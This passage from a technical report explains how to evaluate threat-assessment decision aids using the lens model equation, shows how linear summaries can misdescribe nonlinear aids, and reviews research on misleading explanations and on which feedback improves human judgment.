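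Suppose the noisy twin answers "hostile" whenever its estimate is 50 or more. Its estimates for a fast, high, distant aircraft average 55, so it answers "hostile" on about 69 per cent of runs and scores only 0.15. It scores almost 1 for a fast, low, near aircraft. The average score over all eight combinations is 0.72, which would give an officer little warning about the borderline cases.

### The lens model equation

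Repeated runs show whether an aid is steady, but not whether it is right. For cases with known outcomes, the lens model equation, which Ledyard Tucker put into its usual form in 1964, connects the aid's achievement to its linear fit:

r_a = G R_e R_s + C √(1 − R_e²) √(1 − R_s²)

Here r_a is achievement, the correlation between the aid's outputs and the criterion. R_s is the correlation between the outputs and the predictions of the aid's linear model. R_e is the correlation between the criterion and the predictions of its own linear model, so it measures how well a weighted sum of the cues can predict the criterion. G, or matching, is the correlation between the two models' predictions. C is the correlation between their residuals, the parts of the outputs and the criterion that the models don't predict.

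The equation follows from writing each output and each criterion value as a linear prediction from the cues plus a residual. Least squares makes the residuals uncorrelated with every cue, and so with any weighted sum of the cues. The outputs can therefore correlate with the criterion values only through the two predictions, which give the term with G, and through the two residuals, which give the term with C.

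The equation holds exactly only if the analyst fits both regressions to the same cases with the same cues, and computes all the statistics on those cases. On held-out cases, it is an approximation. Yoon and colleagues replaced the regressions with neural networks. They could still calculate a counterpart for each term, but they point out that these counterparts no longer combine according to the equation.

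Suppose the criterion has many possible values, such as a threat score that investigators assign to each aircraft after an exercise. (A record of hostile or not hostile would restrict which values of G, R_e, R_s and C can occur together.) Let G be 0.95, R_e 0.90 and R_s 0.917, the square root of 0.84. If C is 0, achievement is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.917, or about 0.78. If C is 0.5, the second term adds 0.5 × 0.436 × 0.4, which raises achievement to about 0.87.

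The noisy twin's achievement stays at 0.78 in this setting because random noise is uncorrelated with the truth. The example aid may do better. If fast, low aircraft really are more dangerous than speed and altitude separately indicate, the aid's x₁x₂ term captures this and C is positive. If the term has the wrong sign and C is −0.5, achievement falls to about 0.70. C can also be positive because the aid uses a valid input that the analyst forgot to record, as Karelaia and Hogarth note for human judges.

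A good linear fit can't make up for poor matching. When G and C are both 0, achievement is 0 even if R_s is 1, as with the aid that relied on distance. If G is negative, a perfectly linear aid is worse than useless, because its estimates tend to rise as the threat falls.

The equation can also show whether the linear summary would judge better than the aid itself. Karelaia and Hogarth use the product G R_e for the achievement of a person's linear model, which applies the person's weights consistently. Here it is 0.95 × 0.90, or about 0.86. Replacing the noisy twin with its linear summary would raise achievement from 0.78 to 0.86. Replacing the example aid with its summary would lower achievement slightly if C were 0.5, because the summary discards useful information.

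Dhami and Mumpower describe both R_e and R_s as upper limits on achievement. That is true when the term with C is zero or negligible, which they report is usual in studies of people, but it can be false for a nonlinear aid. If G and C were both 1, the same R_e and R_s would give an achievement above 0.99. A designer who took R_e as the limit might give up on an aid that could still be improved.

Hammond and his colleagues first used the equation to find out why some judges did better than others. They returned to a study in which clinicians with different amounts of training predicted 30 patients' intelligence scores from ten inkblot cues. The groups had similar values of R_s and C, but the clinicians with more training had higher values of G, so their advantage came from how they weighted the cues. An analyst could compare two versions of an aid in the same way.

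### Errors that a correlation misses

Achievement doesn't capture some errors that matter to an operator. If a manufacturer halved all of the example aid's estimates, R², repeatability and r_a would stay the same, but no aircraft would reach 50. Doherty and colleagues acknowledge that the equation leaves out bias because correlations don't reflect differences in means. *Seven components of judgmental forecasting skill* (Stewart and Lusk, 1994) starts instead from a score based on squared forecast errors and includes bias as one of its components.

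An operator can understand a calibration check more easily. The analyst takes the aircraft that the aid rated about 70 per cent likely to be hostile and counts how many were. If only 35 per cent were, the officer should not take the 70 at face value, however high the correlation. The analyst should also count missed attackers and false alarms separately. Karelaia and Hogarth point out that lens-model statistics implicitly penalise both kinds of error equally. That is a poor assumption when a missed attacker may sink the ship and a false alarm may bring down an airliner.

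### When the numbers go out of date

The fit statistics apply to an aid with particular software, sensors and traffic, and may need to be estimated again if any of these change. Sensor noise is easy to overlook because the usual repeatability test feeds the aid the same recorded readings, without using the sensor again. Stewart and Lusk therefore list the reliability of acquiring information separately from that of processing it.

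Suppose the example aid's speed sensor starts to misread slow as fast, or fast as slow, for one aircraft in ten. The aid still responds to its readings as before, and rerunning it on recorded inputs still gives a repeat correlation of 1. But if the same aircraft pass twice, with independent sensor errors, the two sets of estimates correlate at 0.71. The average effect of an aircraft's true speed drops from 40 points to 32. The readings also predict hostility less well, so the analyst has to estimate R_e, G, C and achievement again.

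Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that test results support a claim about reliability only for the exact configuration tested, and that engineers should retest whatever a change affects. Refitting the linear summary after a software update may not be enough. If an update changed the example aid's last term from +10x₁x₂ to −10x₁x₂, every estimate would move by 20 points. The weights would still be 20, 10 and 5, R² would still be 0.84, and the aid would still give identical estimates for identical cases, so the operator's display would look the same. But C might have fallen from 0.5 to −0.5, and achievement from 0.87 to 0.70.

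The analyst can catch this by keeping a fixed set of cases and comparing the aid's individual outputs on them before and after each update. If the aid is deterministic, a single changed output shows that something has changed. With the noisy twin, he needs about 32 runs on the same aircraft before the update and 32 after for a 5-point change in its average estimate to equal two standard errors.

Achievement can also fall while the aid stays the same, for instance if attackers learn to fly high. Rerunning old cases won't reveal this, so the analyst needs recent aircraft whose identity is known, and he may have few. If he finds an achievement of 0.78 in 50 cases, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.64 to 0.87, so a moderate decline could go unnoticed for a long time.

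### What the operator needs to know

The analyst can obtain the weights, linear fit and repeatability just by running the aid. Achievement, matching, R_e, C, calibration and error rates require known outcomes. If he has none, he should state on the display that nobody has measured the aid's accuracy.

When outcomes are available, the operator needs the weights, a warning if the linear summary fits poorly, and the aid's record of hits, misses and false alarms in conditions like hers. If the aid is noisy, she also needs to know how many points its estimate typically changes when it runs again. Matching and C are more useful to the designer, who can change the aid's weights or its nonlinear terms.

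Even a high accuracy is an average over many cases, and Rabanser and colleagues observe that it can't show whether a system fails on particular tasks or at random. Suppose an aid gives the wrong answer for 80 of 800 aircraft, with 100 aircraft in each combination of speed, altitude and distance. The errors might be spread evenly, with ten in each combination. Or they might all be among the slow, low, near aircraft. The aid would then be wrong for 80 of those 100, and an officer looking at one of them should distrust it even though it is right 90 per cent of the time overall.

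Breaking the record down by type of aircraft would reveal the second pattern, provided there were enough known cases of each type. But it wouldn't show whether the aid has misjudged the particular aircraft on her screen. If a deterministic aid misjudged ten of 100 aircraft with identical readings, it gave all 100 the same estimate, and nothing in the readings separates the ten from the rest. To identify one of the ten, she needs information from outside the aid's inputs, such as an answer to a radio call.

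## When does a linear summary misdescribe a nonlinear aid?

A linear summary gives each cue one weight, which is right only if a given change in that cue shifts the aid's estimate by the same amount for every aircraft. Many aids don't work that way, especially those that learn from data. A linear summary of such an aid can predict its estimates well even though the weights are wrong for some aircraft. This can mislead an operator who uses the weights to decide what to do about a faulty sensor or an unusual aircraft.

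### Why weighted sums predict so well

The psychologist Paul Hoffman gave the classic defence of linear summaries in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (1960). He argued that a model describes a judge adequately if it predicts the judgments, whether or not it resembles the judge's mental process. He took the word "paramorphic" from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula, calcium carbonate, but different crystal structures, which the formula doesn't show. Similarly, a weighted sum doesn't show how the judge reached the judgments.

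In one of Hoffman's examples, a psychologist rated people's sociability from eight personality scores. The psychologist described an elaborate method in which scores near the average hardly counted and some mattered only when both scores in a pair were extreme. Hoffman built a model with these features, and its predictions correlated at 0.88 with the ratings, compared with 0.91 for a plain weighted sum.

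That is only one judge, but larger reviews also favour weighted sums. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) combined 35 studies and found that linear models of judges were generally more accurate than the judges themselves. That advantage comes from removing a person's inconsistency, so it doesn't carry over to a deterministic aid.

*Behavioral Decision Theory* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1977) summarises a more general explanation that Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan offered in 1974. Researchers usually apply linear models where each cue is related to the criterion in one direction, or can be recoded so that it is, and where the measurements contain error. Under these conditions a weighted sum fits well even if its weights are not the best ones. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) calls the first condition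 conditional monotonicity, meaning that higher values of a cue go with higher values of the criterion, whatever the values of the other cues.

A rule can meet this condition without being a sum. Suppose an aid scores speed and altitude from 1 to 10 and multiplies the scores. Over all 100 combinations, a weighted sum accounts for 88 per cent of the variance in the products, because raising either score always raises the product.

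The exact weights often matter little as well. Dawes predicted how faculty would rate graduate students from a test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of each student's college. Regression weights gave a correlation of 0.38 on new cases, while equal weights gave 0.48. The example aid's weights are 20, 10 and 5, but on the training range, where fast aircraft usually fly low, an equally weighted sum of the cues would still correlate at 0.93 with the aid's estimates, compared with 0.98 for the best weights.

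Slovic and colleagues conclude that the linearity that researchers found in human judgment may be a property of the linear models they used, not of the judgment itself. An analyst should be equally cautious about concluding that an aid is linear because a weighted sum fits its judgments.

### Good prediction and the real rule

In the multiplication example, each extra point of speed raises the output by the altitude score, which can be anything from 1 to 10. The linear summary gives speed a weight of 5.5, which implies that each extra point always adds 5.5. For an aircraft that scores 1 on speed and 10 on altitude, the summary predicts about 30, but the aid returns 10.

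Hoffman pointed out that even perfect prediction would not reveal the judge's process. In his example, X + Y and the square root of X² + Y² + 2XY give the same answer whenever X + Y is positive, so no one can tell from the judgments which formula the judge uses. This ambiguity is harmless to an operator, since the formulas agree about every aircraft. She faces a greater risk when two rules agree on the analyst's cases but disagree on later ones.

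A linear summary can misdescribe an aid that averages its cues. Slovic and colleagues report that people often average cues even though an additive equation describes their judgments. Suppose an aid averages three threat scores. A weighted sum with weights of one third fits it perfectly as long as all three scores are present. If the distance sensor fails and the aid averages the other two scores, each counts for a half, but the operator's display still shows weights of one third.

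A weighted sum can also fit well yet miss patterns already in the data. Much of the research on clinical judgment used one set of judgments collected by the psychologist Paul Meehl, in which clinicians assessed mental disorder from personality test profiles. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* (1995) reanalysed these judgments with models that accounted for how widely each patient's scores were scattered. These models fitted better than the weighted sum, and the nonlinearity was systematic.

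### One aid, three sets of weights

The example aid's rule is 50 + 20x₁ + 10x₂ + 5x₃ + 10x₁x₂, where x₁ is speed, x₂ is altitude and x₃ is distance. For fast aircraft, x₁ is +1 and the rule becomes 70 + 20x₂ + 5x₃. For slow aircraft, x₁ is −1 and the altitude terms cancel, which leaves 30 + 5x₃. Altitude therefore has a weight of 20 when the aircraft is fast and 0 when it is slow. The linear summary gives altitude a weight of 10, which is the average of the two and is wrong for both fast and slow aircraft.

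An analyst could get any of these weights without making a mistake, depending on his cases:

| Cases used | Speed | Altitude | Distance | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight combinations | 20 | 10 | 5 | 0.84 |
| Fast aircraft only | no estimate | 20 | 5 | 1.00 |
| Slow aircraft only | no estimate | 0 | 5 | 1.00 |

Speed has no estimate in the last two rows because it doesn't vary there. Both partial sets give a perfect fit, so R² doesn't show that the weights would change with different traffic. Two ships with the same aid could display different weights for altitude, each correct for its own data, if one had logged fighters and the other helicopters.

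Suppose the altitude sensor starts to confuse high and low. An officer who reads "+20 points" on her display will expect a wrong reading to shift the estimate by 20 points. A wrong reading actually shifts it by 40 points for a fast aircraft, so she trusts that estimate too much, and doesn't change it at all for a slow one, so she may throw away a good estimate.

This is a fairly mild case, because low altitude never reduces the estimate. If the last term were 15x₁x₂, low altitude would raise the estimate by 50 points for fast aircraft and lower it by 10 for slow ones. The display would still show +20, which has the wrong sign for half the aircraft.

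### Thresholds, vetoes and curves

Suppose an aid returns 10 for any aircraft below 500 knots and 90 for any at or above it. A line fitted to cases spread evenly from 200 to 600 knots rises by 90 points over that range and has an R² of 0.56. According to the line, going from 300 to 400 knots adds 22.5 points, but the aid's estimate doesn't change. Going from 495 to 505 knots adds 80 points to the estimate, but only about 2 according to the line. An operator who relied on this line wouldn't know that a sensor error of 2 knots could change the estimate for an aircraft at 498 knots from 10 to 90.

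A veto is harder to notice because it may affect few cases. An aid might compute 50 + 20x₁ + 10x₂ + 5x₃, but return 0 if the aircraft replies with a valid friendly code. If 2 aircraft in 100 reply, and replies are unrelated to the other cues, a linear summary that includes the code has an R² of 0.98. The summary treats the code as a deduction of 50 points. For a fast, low, near aircraft with a friendly code, such as a fighter coming home, it predicts 34 and the aid returns 0. The R² is high because such aircraft are rare, but the veto exists for these cases.

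*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) cites Brehmer's observation that nonlinear components usually account for only a small part of the variance in human judgments. But a component that accounts for little variance can still be the most important part of the rule, as with the friendly code.

An aid may respond the same way to both extremes of a cue. For example, it might return 70 for aircraft that are unusually low or unusually high, and 30 for those in between. If a third of the cases fall in each group, the rise on one side cancels the fall on the other, and altitude gets a weight of zero. The R² is also zero, so the analyst can tell that the linear summary fits poorly. If the analyst tests only the two extremes, the aid returns 70 every time, and the results give no sign that altitude matters.

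In a pure interaction, no cue has an effect on average. Suppose an aid compares the altitude that an aircraft reports by radio with its altitude on radar, and each is either high or low. The aid returns 90 if they differ and 10 if they match. If all four combinations are equally common, a linear fit gives both cues zero weight and has an R² of zero, although the two readings completely determine the output. When aircraft that report a high altitude and aircraft that report a low one are fitted separately, the fit is perfect in both groups, and the radar reading has a large effect with opposite signs in the two groups.

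### Missing and correlated cues

The summary can also be wrong about an aid that adds up its inputs, if the analyst leaves one out. Suppose the aid computes 50 + 10x₁ + 20h, where h is +1 for aircraft heading towards the ship and −1 for those heading away, and nobody recorded the headings. If heading is unrelated to speed, the analyst gets the correct weight of 10 for speed, but an R² of only 0.20. If eight in ten fast aircraft head towards the ship and eight in ten slow ones head away, R² rises to 0.65, but the weight for speed rises to 22, more than double the correct value.

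Studies of people show signs of the same problem. Karelaia and Hogarth found that C, the correlation between the two linear models' residuals, averaged 0.03 when experimenters supplied the cues and 0.13 when judges had to find them. They infer that the second group used information the researchers hadn't recorded.

Hoffman describes the opposite error, in which a cue that the judge may never have seen gets a large weight. In his example, one cue is uncorrelated with the judgments but has a correlation of 0.71 with a second cue that is correlated with them. Regression gives the first cue a standardised weight of −0.57, because subtracting it removes variation in the second cue that is unrelated to the judgments. By checking an aid's inputs, an analyst can avoid concluding that it uses a cue it never receives.

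Correlation between cues can also cause a summary to hide one of them completely. Suppose an aid gives 80 to aircraft registered in one country and 20 to all others, and half the traffic comes from that country. Its aircraft take the northern route 99 times in 100, and the others take the southern route just as often. A summary that mentions only the route has an R² of 0.96, so the operator would think that the aid judges aircraft by where they fly. If the analyst had included both cues, the regression could have given all the weight to registration, because a few aircraft take the other route. If route and registration always agreed, no regression on the log could separate their effects.

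A linear summary can also give weight to a cue that the aid does not use. COMPAS is a proprietary system that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race had a weight, and accused the system of depending on race. Rudin (2018) objects in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and that its scores may be related to race only because race is correlated with age and criminal history. She suggests calling models like ProPublica's "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

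### An experiment with misleading explanations

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) tested whether explanations of this kind could win people's trust. They asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant a bail system should use. The students objected most to race and gender, and they most wanted the system to use prior jail terms and prior failures to appear in court.

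The researchers then built a system that did the reverse, with if-then rules that used race and gender and ignored the two facts the students most wanted. They also wrote three explanations of the system as if-then rules, which mentioned different facts but matched its decisions about equally well. Forty-one of the students each saw either the actual rules or one explanation and said whether they would trust the system enough to deploy it.

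| What the students saw | Agreement with the system | Students who trusted it |
|---|---|---|
| The actual rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender and the wanted facts | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only the wanted facts | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten people, so the percentages are uncertain, but the gap between the first two rows and the last two is very large. The students had been told that the explanations were correlational, not causal. The reasons they gave were mostly about whether race and gender appeared in the explanations. The experiment shows that an explanation can mislead people even when it matches a system's outputs almost all the time. It doesn't show how often this happens by accident, because the researchers designed the explanations to mislead.

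Later work has made agreement easier to measure, but this problem remains. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, add up the effects an explanation gives for each input and check how well the total predicts the model's output on new cases. When they deliberately damaged explanations, some widely used quality measures gave the damaged versions higher scores. Their own test is more demanding, but it still measures prediction, so two explanations that make the same predictions on every test case get the same score, even if only one identifies the cue the model uses.

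In the registration example, an analyst who can run the aid can settle the question by changing one cue and leaving the other alone.

### Checks and repairs

The analyst first plots the summary's misses against each cue. If the aid is deterministic, any pattern is real. The U-shaped effect of altitude would appear as a curve, and the 500-knot threshold as a jump. These plots would not reveal the problem with the example aid, because the summary's misses average zero whether aircraft are grouped by speed or by altitude. The analyst has to look at pairs of cues to see that the summary is 10 points too low for fast, low aircraft and 10 points too high for fast, high ones. These checks add nothing to the operator's display, but they take the analyst longer as the number of cues grows, since ten cues make 45 pairs.

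Once he knows the pattern, he can add terms to the equation. A squared term reproduces the U-shaped aid exactly, and the product x₁x₂ raises the example aid's R² from 0.84 to 1. If he has found where the threshold is, he can add a yes-or-no cue for "at least 500 knots".

Sometimes a linear model only needs a cue rescaled. Dawes describes a study in which Robert Libby asked 43 loan officers to predict bankruptcies from financial ratios. Libby found that 77 per cent of the officers were more accurate than linear models of their judgments. Many of the ratios had very uneven distributions, so Lewis Goldberg rescaled them and fitted the models again. This time the models were more accurate than 72 per cent of the officers.

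Extra terms make the equation much harder to read. With ten cues, their squares and all their pairs, it has 65 weights. The weights of the single cues also no longer mean what an operator would expect. If the analyst codes the example aid's cues as 0 and 1 and includes the product, the equation is 25 + 20x₁ + 0x₂ + 10x₃ + 40x₁x₂. It gives the same estimates as before, but altitude's own weight is now zero because in this coding it describes altitude's effect only for slow aircraft, so a bar chart of these weights would be worse than the original summary.

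Replacing the bars with curves doesn't solve the problem either. Selbæk and Hammer prove that when the inputs are independent, adding up each input's average effect gives the best additive description of a model. The cues are independent across the example aid's eight combinations, so no display that treats them one at a time can reproduce more than 84 per cent of the variance.

Separate weights for separate regions are easier to read:

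```
FAST AIRCRAFT (average estimate: 70)
Altitude   high to low    ████████████████████   +40 points
Distance   far to near    █████                  +10 points

SLOW AIRCRAFT (average estimate: 30)
Altitude   high to low                             0 points
Distance   far to near    █████                  +10 points
```

The software can show only the half that applies to the aircraft on the screen. Lakkaraju and Bastani tried something similar with the six law students who had not taken part in the main experiment. These students could ask for explanations that set out the system's rules separately by race or gender, and only one trusted the system. Six people are too few to establish much, but the result is close to the 9.1 per cent who trusted it after seeing the actual rules.

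Using regions becomes harder when several cues need splitting, because each two-way split doubles the number of displays and leaves fewer cases for each. The boundaries between regions can also be artificial. If the aid responds smoothly to speed, a boundary at 400 knots may give aircraft at 399 and 401 knots different displays although the aid treats them almost identically.

The operator should know which aircraft any summary covers. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) quotes a warning that models fitted to the same data, with similarly good test results, can disagree outside the range of those data. The simplest way to describe the range is to give a minimum and maximum for each cue, but this can miss a gap in how the cues combine. Suppose the analyst's log contains slow aircraft at both altitudes, but fast ones only at low altitude. A weighted sum fits these cases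 perfectly and gives altitude a weight of zero. A fast, high aircraft has both readings within their ranges, but the log contains no aircraft with that combination. The weighted sum predicts an average of 90 for such aircraft, while the aid's actual average is 50.

The software could warn the operator when few of the analyst's cases resemble the current aircraft. With many cues, though, almost every aircraft is new in some respect, and she may learn to ignore the warning. The software can also compare the aid's estimate with the summary's prediction for that aircraft and warn her if they differ by more than a set amount. For the fighter with the friendly code, the aid's estimate is 0 and the summary's prediction is 34, so the software could replace the bars with "The usual weights don't apply to this aircraft". She would need to understand that the warning concerns the summary and doesn't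 mean the aid is wrong. This comparison also can't detect when the summary predicts the right number from the wrong cue.

### Building a transparent aid instead

Rudin thinks that people who make important decisions shouldn't have to rely on such repairs. "Explanations must be wrong," she writes, because an explanation that matched the original model completely would make the original unnecessary. An explanation that matches the model in 90 per cent of cases is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and the user can't tell which those are. She wants designers to build a model that people can read in the first place.

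She also denies that this usually reduces accuracy. She reports that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well when the data consist of meaningful, structured measurements. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from interpreting the results, finding faults in the data and correcting them. For predicting re-arrest, a model with three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences was as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information.

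Transparency also helps a user combine a system's estimate with what she knows from elsewhere. COMPAS leaves out how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. If they could read the model, they would see that they had to account for the seriousness themselves. An officer who hears a pilot's voice on the radio also needs to know what her aid leaves out.

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) extends the argument by pointing out that many different models often predict the same data about equally well, so there is a good chance that at least one is simple. The paper recommends interpretable models as the default for many high-stakes decisions, and notes that someone who receives an explanation cannot judge its quality.

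Critics reply that someone has to find the simple model. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) says that matching a black box's accuracy with an interpretable model takes a lot of specialist knowledge, so transparency may require more work from designers rather than a loss of accuracy. It adds that physicists still dispute whether accuracy suffers as well. According to *Transparent AI* (2025), the accuracy gap is likely to be larger where the data have very many dimensions or the task involves subtle patterns. An aid that works from raw radar returns is a more plausible exception to Rudin's argument than one that combines speed, altitude and distance. Rudin herself notes another obstacle, that companies make money from secret models. An officer whose ship already carries such a model can't replace it during her watch, and a summary with a clear warning may be the best she can get.

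For a buyer who is still choosing an aid, Rudin's argument is strongest when the linear summary works well. In the earlier calculation with C at 0.5, the example aid had an achievement of 0.87, and its linear summary would have reached 0.86. Few buyers would accept a secret rule for that difference. But the buyer should test the summary on the rare cases that matter most before using it in place of the aid. The summary of the aid with the friendly code had an R² of 0.98, yet it would rate a friendly fighter returning home as 34 per cent likely to be hostile.

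## Which kinds of feedback improved human judgment?

A summary of an aid is worth showing only if people judge better after seeing it. In experiments where people learned to weigh cues, they improved mostly when they learned how the cues related to the truth, and learning about their own weights helped little. An aid's weights describe how the aid uses the cues, which is different from both, so it isn't obvious which result applies.

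### Weights compared with outcomes

*Annotated Bibliography of Cue Probability Learning Studies* (Holzworth, 1999) summarises several decades of this work. In Todd and Hammond's 1965 experiment, 72 students estimated a number from the size of a circle, the position of a line across it and the position of a pointer on its edge. Students who saw lens-model statistics did better than those who were shown only the right number after each estimate. Students who received both did no better than those who saw only the statistics.

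People can learn a simple task from outcomes alone. Another 1965 study gave 29 nurses three cues and told them the outcome of every prediction. The nurses ranked the cues correctly within 20 trials. When the experimenters reversed the cues' weights after 100 trials, the nurses took another 40 to 60 trials to adjust.

Small weights seem to be harder to learn from outcomes alone. Robert Wigton and his colleagues had medical students diagnose urinary tract infections in simulated patients. Students who saw their own weights beside the correct ones improved much faster than those who were told only the outcomes. The outcome group partly corrected its weights for the most important findings but hardly changed the rest.

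Wigton's students may have benefited from seeing the correct weights, their own weights or the difference between them, and the experiment doesn't show which. Durbin's experiment has the same problem. Cognitive feedback raised achievement, consistency and matching, but participants had several kinds of feedback available. An early study by J. R. Newton offers some evidence about which kind helps. Participants predicted students' grades from four cues, and several groups received their achievement score plus different sets of statistics. The three sets that included each cue's relation to actual grades significantly improved accuracy.

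### Separating the components

Balzer and colleagues tested the components directly in 1992. They asked 133 undergraduates to predict how many games major league baseball teams would win. The students came back a week later, received one of four kinds of feedback or none, and did the task again.

All three groups that received task information, which describes how the cues relate to the criterion, outperformed the group with no feedback. Students who saw only cognitive information, here the weights they gave the cues, did not outperform that group. Adding cognitive information to task information did not improve performance further, and neither did adding functional validity information, such as achievement, to both.

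With about 27 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. Two groups of that size give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about three quarters of a standard deviation. The students' opinions would not have shown which feedback worked better, because the groups did not differ in how understandable or helpful they found their feedback. Designers should therefore be wary of choosing a display because operators say they like it.

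Balzer, Hammer and colleagues (1994), in *Effects of cognitive feedback components, display format, and elaboration on performance*, repeated the experiment with 323 undergraduates. They gave the same four kinds of feedback as numbers or graphs, with either the typical amount of detail or more. Task information was again necessary for improvement. Format and detail made little difference, even though about 160 students saw each format, enough to detect a fairly small effect.

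Neither experiment tested functional validity information by itself. This information includes an aid's accuracy record, so people designing a display for an aid can't tell from these experiments whether showing that record alone improves people's judgment.

People may have gained so little from seeing their own weights because they had no standard to compare them with. The weights may also have drawn their attention to themselves. *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (1996), a review, suggests that feedback works less well as it draws attention away from the task and towards the self. An aid's weights shouldn't draw attention to the self, since they aren't about the operator, but they also lack a standard.

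### When task information did not help

The largest of these experiments found no benefit from task information. Castellan (1972), in *The Effect of Different Types of Feedback in Multiple-Cue Probability Learning*, had 972 students predict whether an arrow would point left or right, based on a shape (a square or a triangle) and the direction of the bars that formed it. Everyone learned the outcome of all 300 trials. Every 10 or 20 trials, the students also saw their percentage of correct answers, the cues' true weights, their own weights, or both sets of weights. None of these additions improved performance, and some seemed to make it worse.

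The way the experimenters described the weights may explain this. They described a scale from zero, for a useless cue, to one, for a cue that allowed perfect prediction. A student could learn that shape mattered, but not whether a square meant left or right. Some students also saw weights computed from only their last 10 or 20 trials. With 20 trials, a true correlation of 0.6 can easily produce an estimate anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8.

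Castellan also describes an experiment by Hammond in which the cues had a nonlinear relation to the criterion. Graphs or verbal descriptions of the relation helped the participants, but correlations didn't. If the baseball graphs and numbers in the 1994 study contained the same information, this is compatible with its finding that format hardly matters, because Hammond's graphs showed a curve that a correlation could not. In an aid's display, labels such as "slow to fast" and an accurate description of any nonlinearity are therefore likely to matter more than the choice between bars and numbers.

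### The meta-analysis

Karelaia and Hogarth combined the results of about fifty years of lens-model studies and found, in both versions of their analysis, that task information is the most effective feedback. Their 2007 working paper, the source of the detailed figures here, covers 259 task environments from 78 papers, where each environment is a judgment task given to one group of people. The version published in 2008 covers 249 environments from 86 papers.

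Mean achievement was 0.55. Mean matching (G) was 0.81, mean consistency (R_s) was 0.80, and the mean correlation between the residuals (C) was only 0.05. The researchers measured learning by comparing the product G R_s in the first and last blocks of trials. This product combines how well people's weights match the task with how consistently they apply them. It leaves out the predictability of the task, which people can't change.

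| Feedback | G R_s at the start | Average gain | Environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.28 | 10 |
| Outcomes | 0.53 | 0.17 | 92 |
| Own policy | 0.48 | 0.25 | 25 |
| Task information | 0.35 | 0.35 | 19 |

The averages alone are weak evidence that task information helps. Its advantage over no feedback is only 0.07, both groups of environments are small, and people who received task information started lower, so they had more room to improve. In the regressions, groups that started 0.1 lower gained about 0.03 to 0.06 more, so the difference in starting levels could explain the whole 0.07. People also improved a lot without feedback, which shows that practice helps, perhaps by making them more consistent.

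The regressions also adjusted for task differences, such as the number of cues and how strongly they were correlated. With these adjustments, task information added between 0.08 and 0.12 to the gain in G R_s. Neither outcome feedback nor information about one's own policy, which Karelaia and Hogarth call cognitive feedback, had a significant effect.

Task information had no significant effect on achievement in these regressions. An effect on achievement would be harder to detect, because in a task of average predictability a gain of 0.10 in G R_s raises achievement by only about 0.08. Still, the meta-analysis is stronger evidence that task information improves people's weights and consistency than that it makes their judgments more accurate. The best evidence that it improves accuracy is the 1992 experiment.

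Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, object that earlier meta-analyses did not correct for measurement error, which can bias the averages. They excluded studies with feedback, so their results can't be used to check the ranking of feedback types. They argue that people such as managers and doctors often get little reliable feedback in their daily work.

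### Are an aid's weights task information?

An aid's weights are cognitive information about the aid's judgments rather than the user's own. In the 1992 and 1994 experiments, people saw their own weights, so the disappointing results for cognitive information don't settle whether seeing an aid's weights would help. The closest human parallel is probably studies in which one person tried to predict another's judgments, but Karelaia and Hogarth left those out.

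An operator could use the weights as a lesson about aircraft or as a description of an adviser. These uses lead to different predictions, which an invented example can show. Suppose the true threat score depends on speed, altitude and distance with weights of 20, 10 and 5, and the cues are uncorrelated. A good aid uses weights of 15, 15 and 5, which gives a matching of 0.95. A poor aid uses 5, 10 and 20, which gives 0.57. Both are exact weighted sums. The operator has the average matching and consistency from the meta-analysis, 0.81 and 0.80. If R_e, the linear predictability of the threat score, is 0.90 and C is zero, the lens model equation gives these achievements:

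| Basis of the operator's judgments | Good aid | Poor aid |
|---|---|---|
| Her own weights | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| The aid's weights, which she applies herself | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| The aid's estimates, which she accepts unchanged | 0.86 | 0.51 |

If she uses the weights to learn about aircraft, her own judgments should improve with a good aid and get worse with a poor one, even after the aid is switched off. She can't tell from the display which is happening, because weights of 5, 10 and 20 look as authoritative as weights of 15, 15 and 5.

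Even with the good aid, she would do better accepting its estimates than applying its weights herself, because the aid is more consistent. Time pressure may widen this difference in consistency. In an experiment by Howard Rothstein that Holzworth summarises, time pressure made people less consistent in tasks with curved relations, although their matching did not change. Learning the good aid's weights would mainly help her when the aid is unavailable.

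But people don't always follow good advice. Hal Arkes, Robyn Dawes and Caryn Christensen gave students a rule that was right 70 per cent of the time. Students they warned not to abandon the rule did better than students they told that 70 per cent was about as well as anyone could do. People who had expertise, or thought they had, used the rule less and did worse. A display of sensible weights could improve an operator's judgments without teaching her anything about aircraft, if it persuaded her to rely more on a good aid. The display could also encourage her to second-guess the aid.

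If an officer treats the weights as a description of an adviser, their value depends on what she already knows. If she knows how much each cue should count, she can see that the poor aid gives speed too little weight and distance too much. She can then raise its estimates for fast, distant aircraft, which are 30 points too low, and lower its estimates for slow, near ones, which are 30 points too high. The good aid's estimates are never more than 10 points off, so she gains less by correcting them. On this reading, displaying the weights should help most with a poor aid, by limiting the harm it does.

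An officer without that knowledge can't tell whether the aid's weights are right, so she should gain little with either aid. If she wrongly believes that distance matters most, the display could make her judgments worse. She may reject the good aid because its weights differ from hers, and trust the poor one because it also gives distance the most weight.

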